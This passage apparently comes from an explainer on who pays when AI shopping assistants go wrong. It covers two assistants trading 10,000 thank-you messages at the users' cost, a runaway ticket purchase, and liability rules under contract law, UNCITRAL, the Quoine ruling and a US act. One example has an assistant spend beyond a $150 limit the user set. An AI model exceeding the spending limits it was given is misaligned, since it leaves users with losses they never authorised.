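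### A bill without a deal

In the second case, Marta's and Joel's assistants exchange 10,000 thank-you messages. If each message is 50 tokens long and the assistants reread the full thread before each reply, they read about 2.5 billion tokens in total. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $2,500, or $1,250 for each user.

Marta and Joel have no contract with each other, so the rules on mistaken deals don't help them. Marta could accuse Joel of carelessness, but courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between people who have no contract. Joel could make the same complaint about her, since each assistant wrote half the messages.

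What Marta owes for the loop depends on her contract with the company that sells her the tokens. If she pays by use, she will probably owe the $1,250, unless the terms include a cap or consumer law protects her. She might argue under Article 8 that the company could see from its own records that nobody wanted 5,000 thank-you messages. That would be a new use of the article, and the company's terms could exclude it. If she pays a flat monthly fee, the company bears the cost of the loop, up to any usage limit it has set.

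### Who should pay?

The argument for holding the user to the agreement is that Marta chose the assistant, wrote its instructions and would have kept any good deal it found. For trade, UNCITRAL also starts from the principle that whoever uses a program bears the risk of its output. This encourages users to set limits, but only if they understand the danger and the product has limits that work.

Most users would have little reason to guard against runaway purchases. Say an assistant has a million users, and one in 10,000 loses $2,200 to a runaway purchase each year. The losses total $220,000, but the average user's share is 22 cents, which isn't worth five minutes in a settings menu. If the assistant's provider had to pay, it would have good reason to spend $50,000 on a price limit that prevented most of these losses. The provider can also change the software, which most users can't.

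But a provider that pays for every bad purchase might make the assistant ask for approval so often that it becomes useless, and users would have less reason to be careful. The provider is also hard to identify when somebody runs open-source software such as OpenClaw with a model from another company.

A platform such as a ticket site can see the bids from both sides and stop them. It may need an incentive to do so, because a site that charges 10% earns $235 from a $2,350 sale but only $15 from a $150 sale. Making the site pay for runaway deals would reverse that incentive. The Quoine ruling had a similar effect, since the exchange that caused the fault was held liable for reversing the trades. But a ticket site doesn't know Marta's limit, and it might cancel genuine bids to protect itself. Assistants that bargain by email have no such platform.

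Mance's approach puts the loss on the seller, who often gives up only a windfall. That would give sellers a reason to question absurd bids before accepting them. The result is less fair if the seller has turned away other buyers, much as cancelling stock trades in 2010 could hurt traders who had already resold their shares.

Section 10 of the US act suggests a compromise. Its rule on agreed procedures puts the loss on the party that could have caught the error. If Marta entered a limit of $150 and the software exceeded it, the provider was in the best position to prevent the loss and should pay the excess. If the software prompted her to approve a higher limit and she entered $2,500, she should pay. If the provider offered no way to set a limit, it should have to explain why, since otherwise the easiest way to avoid liability would be to leave the limit out.
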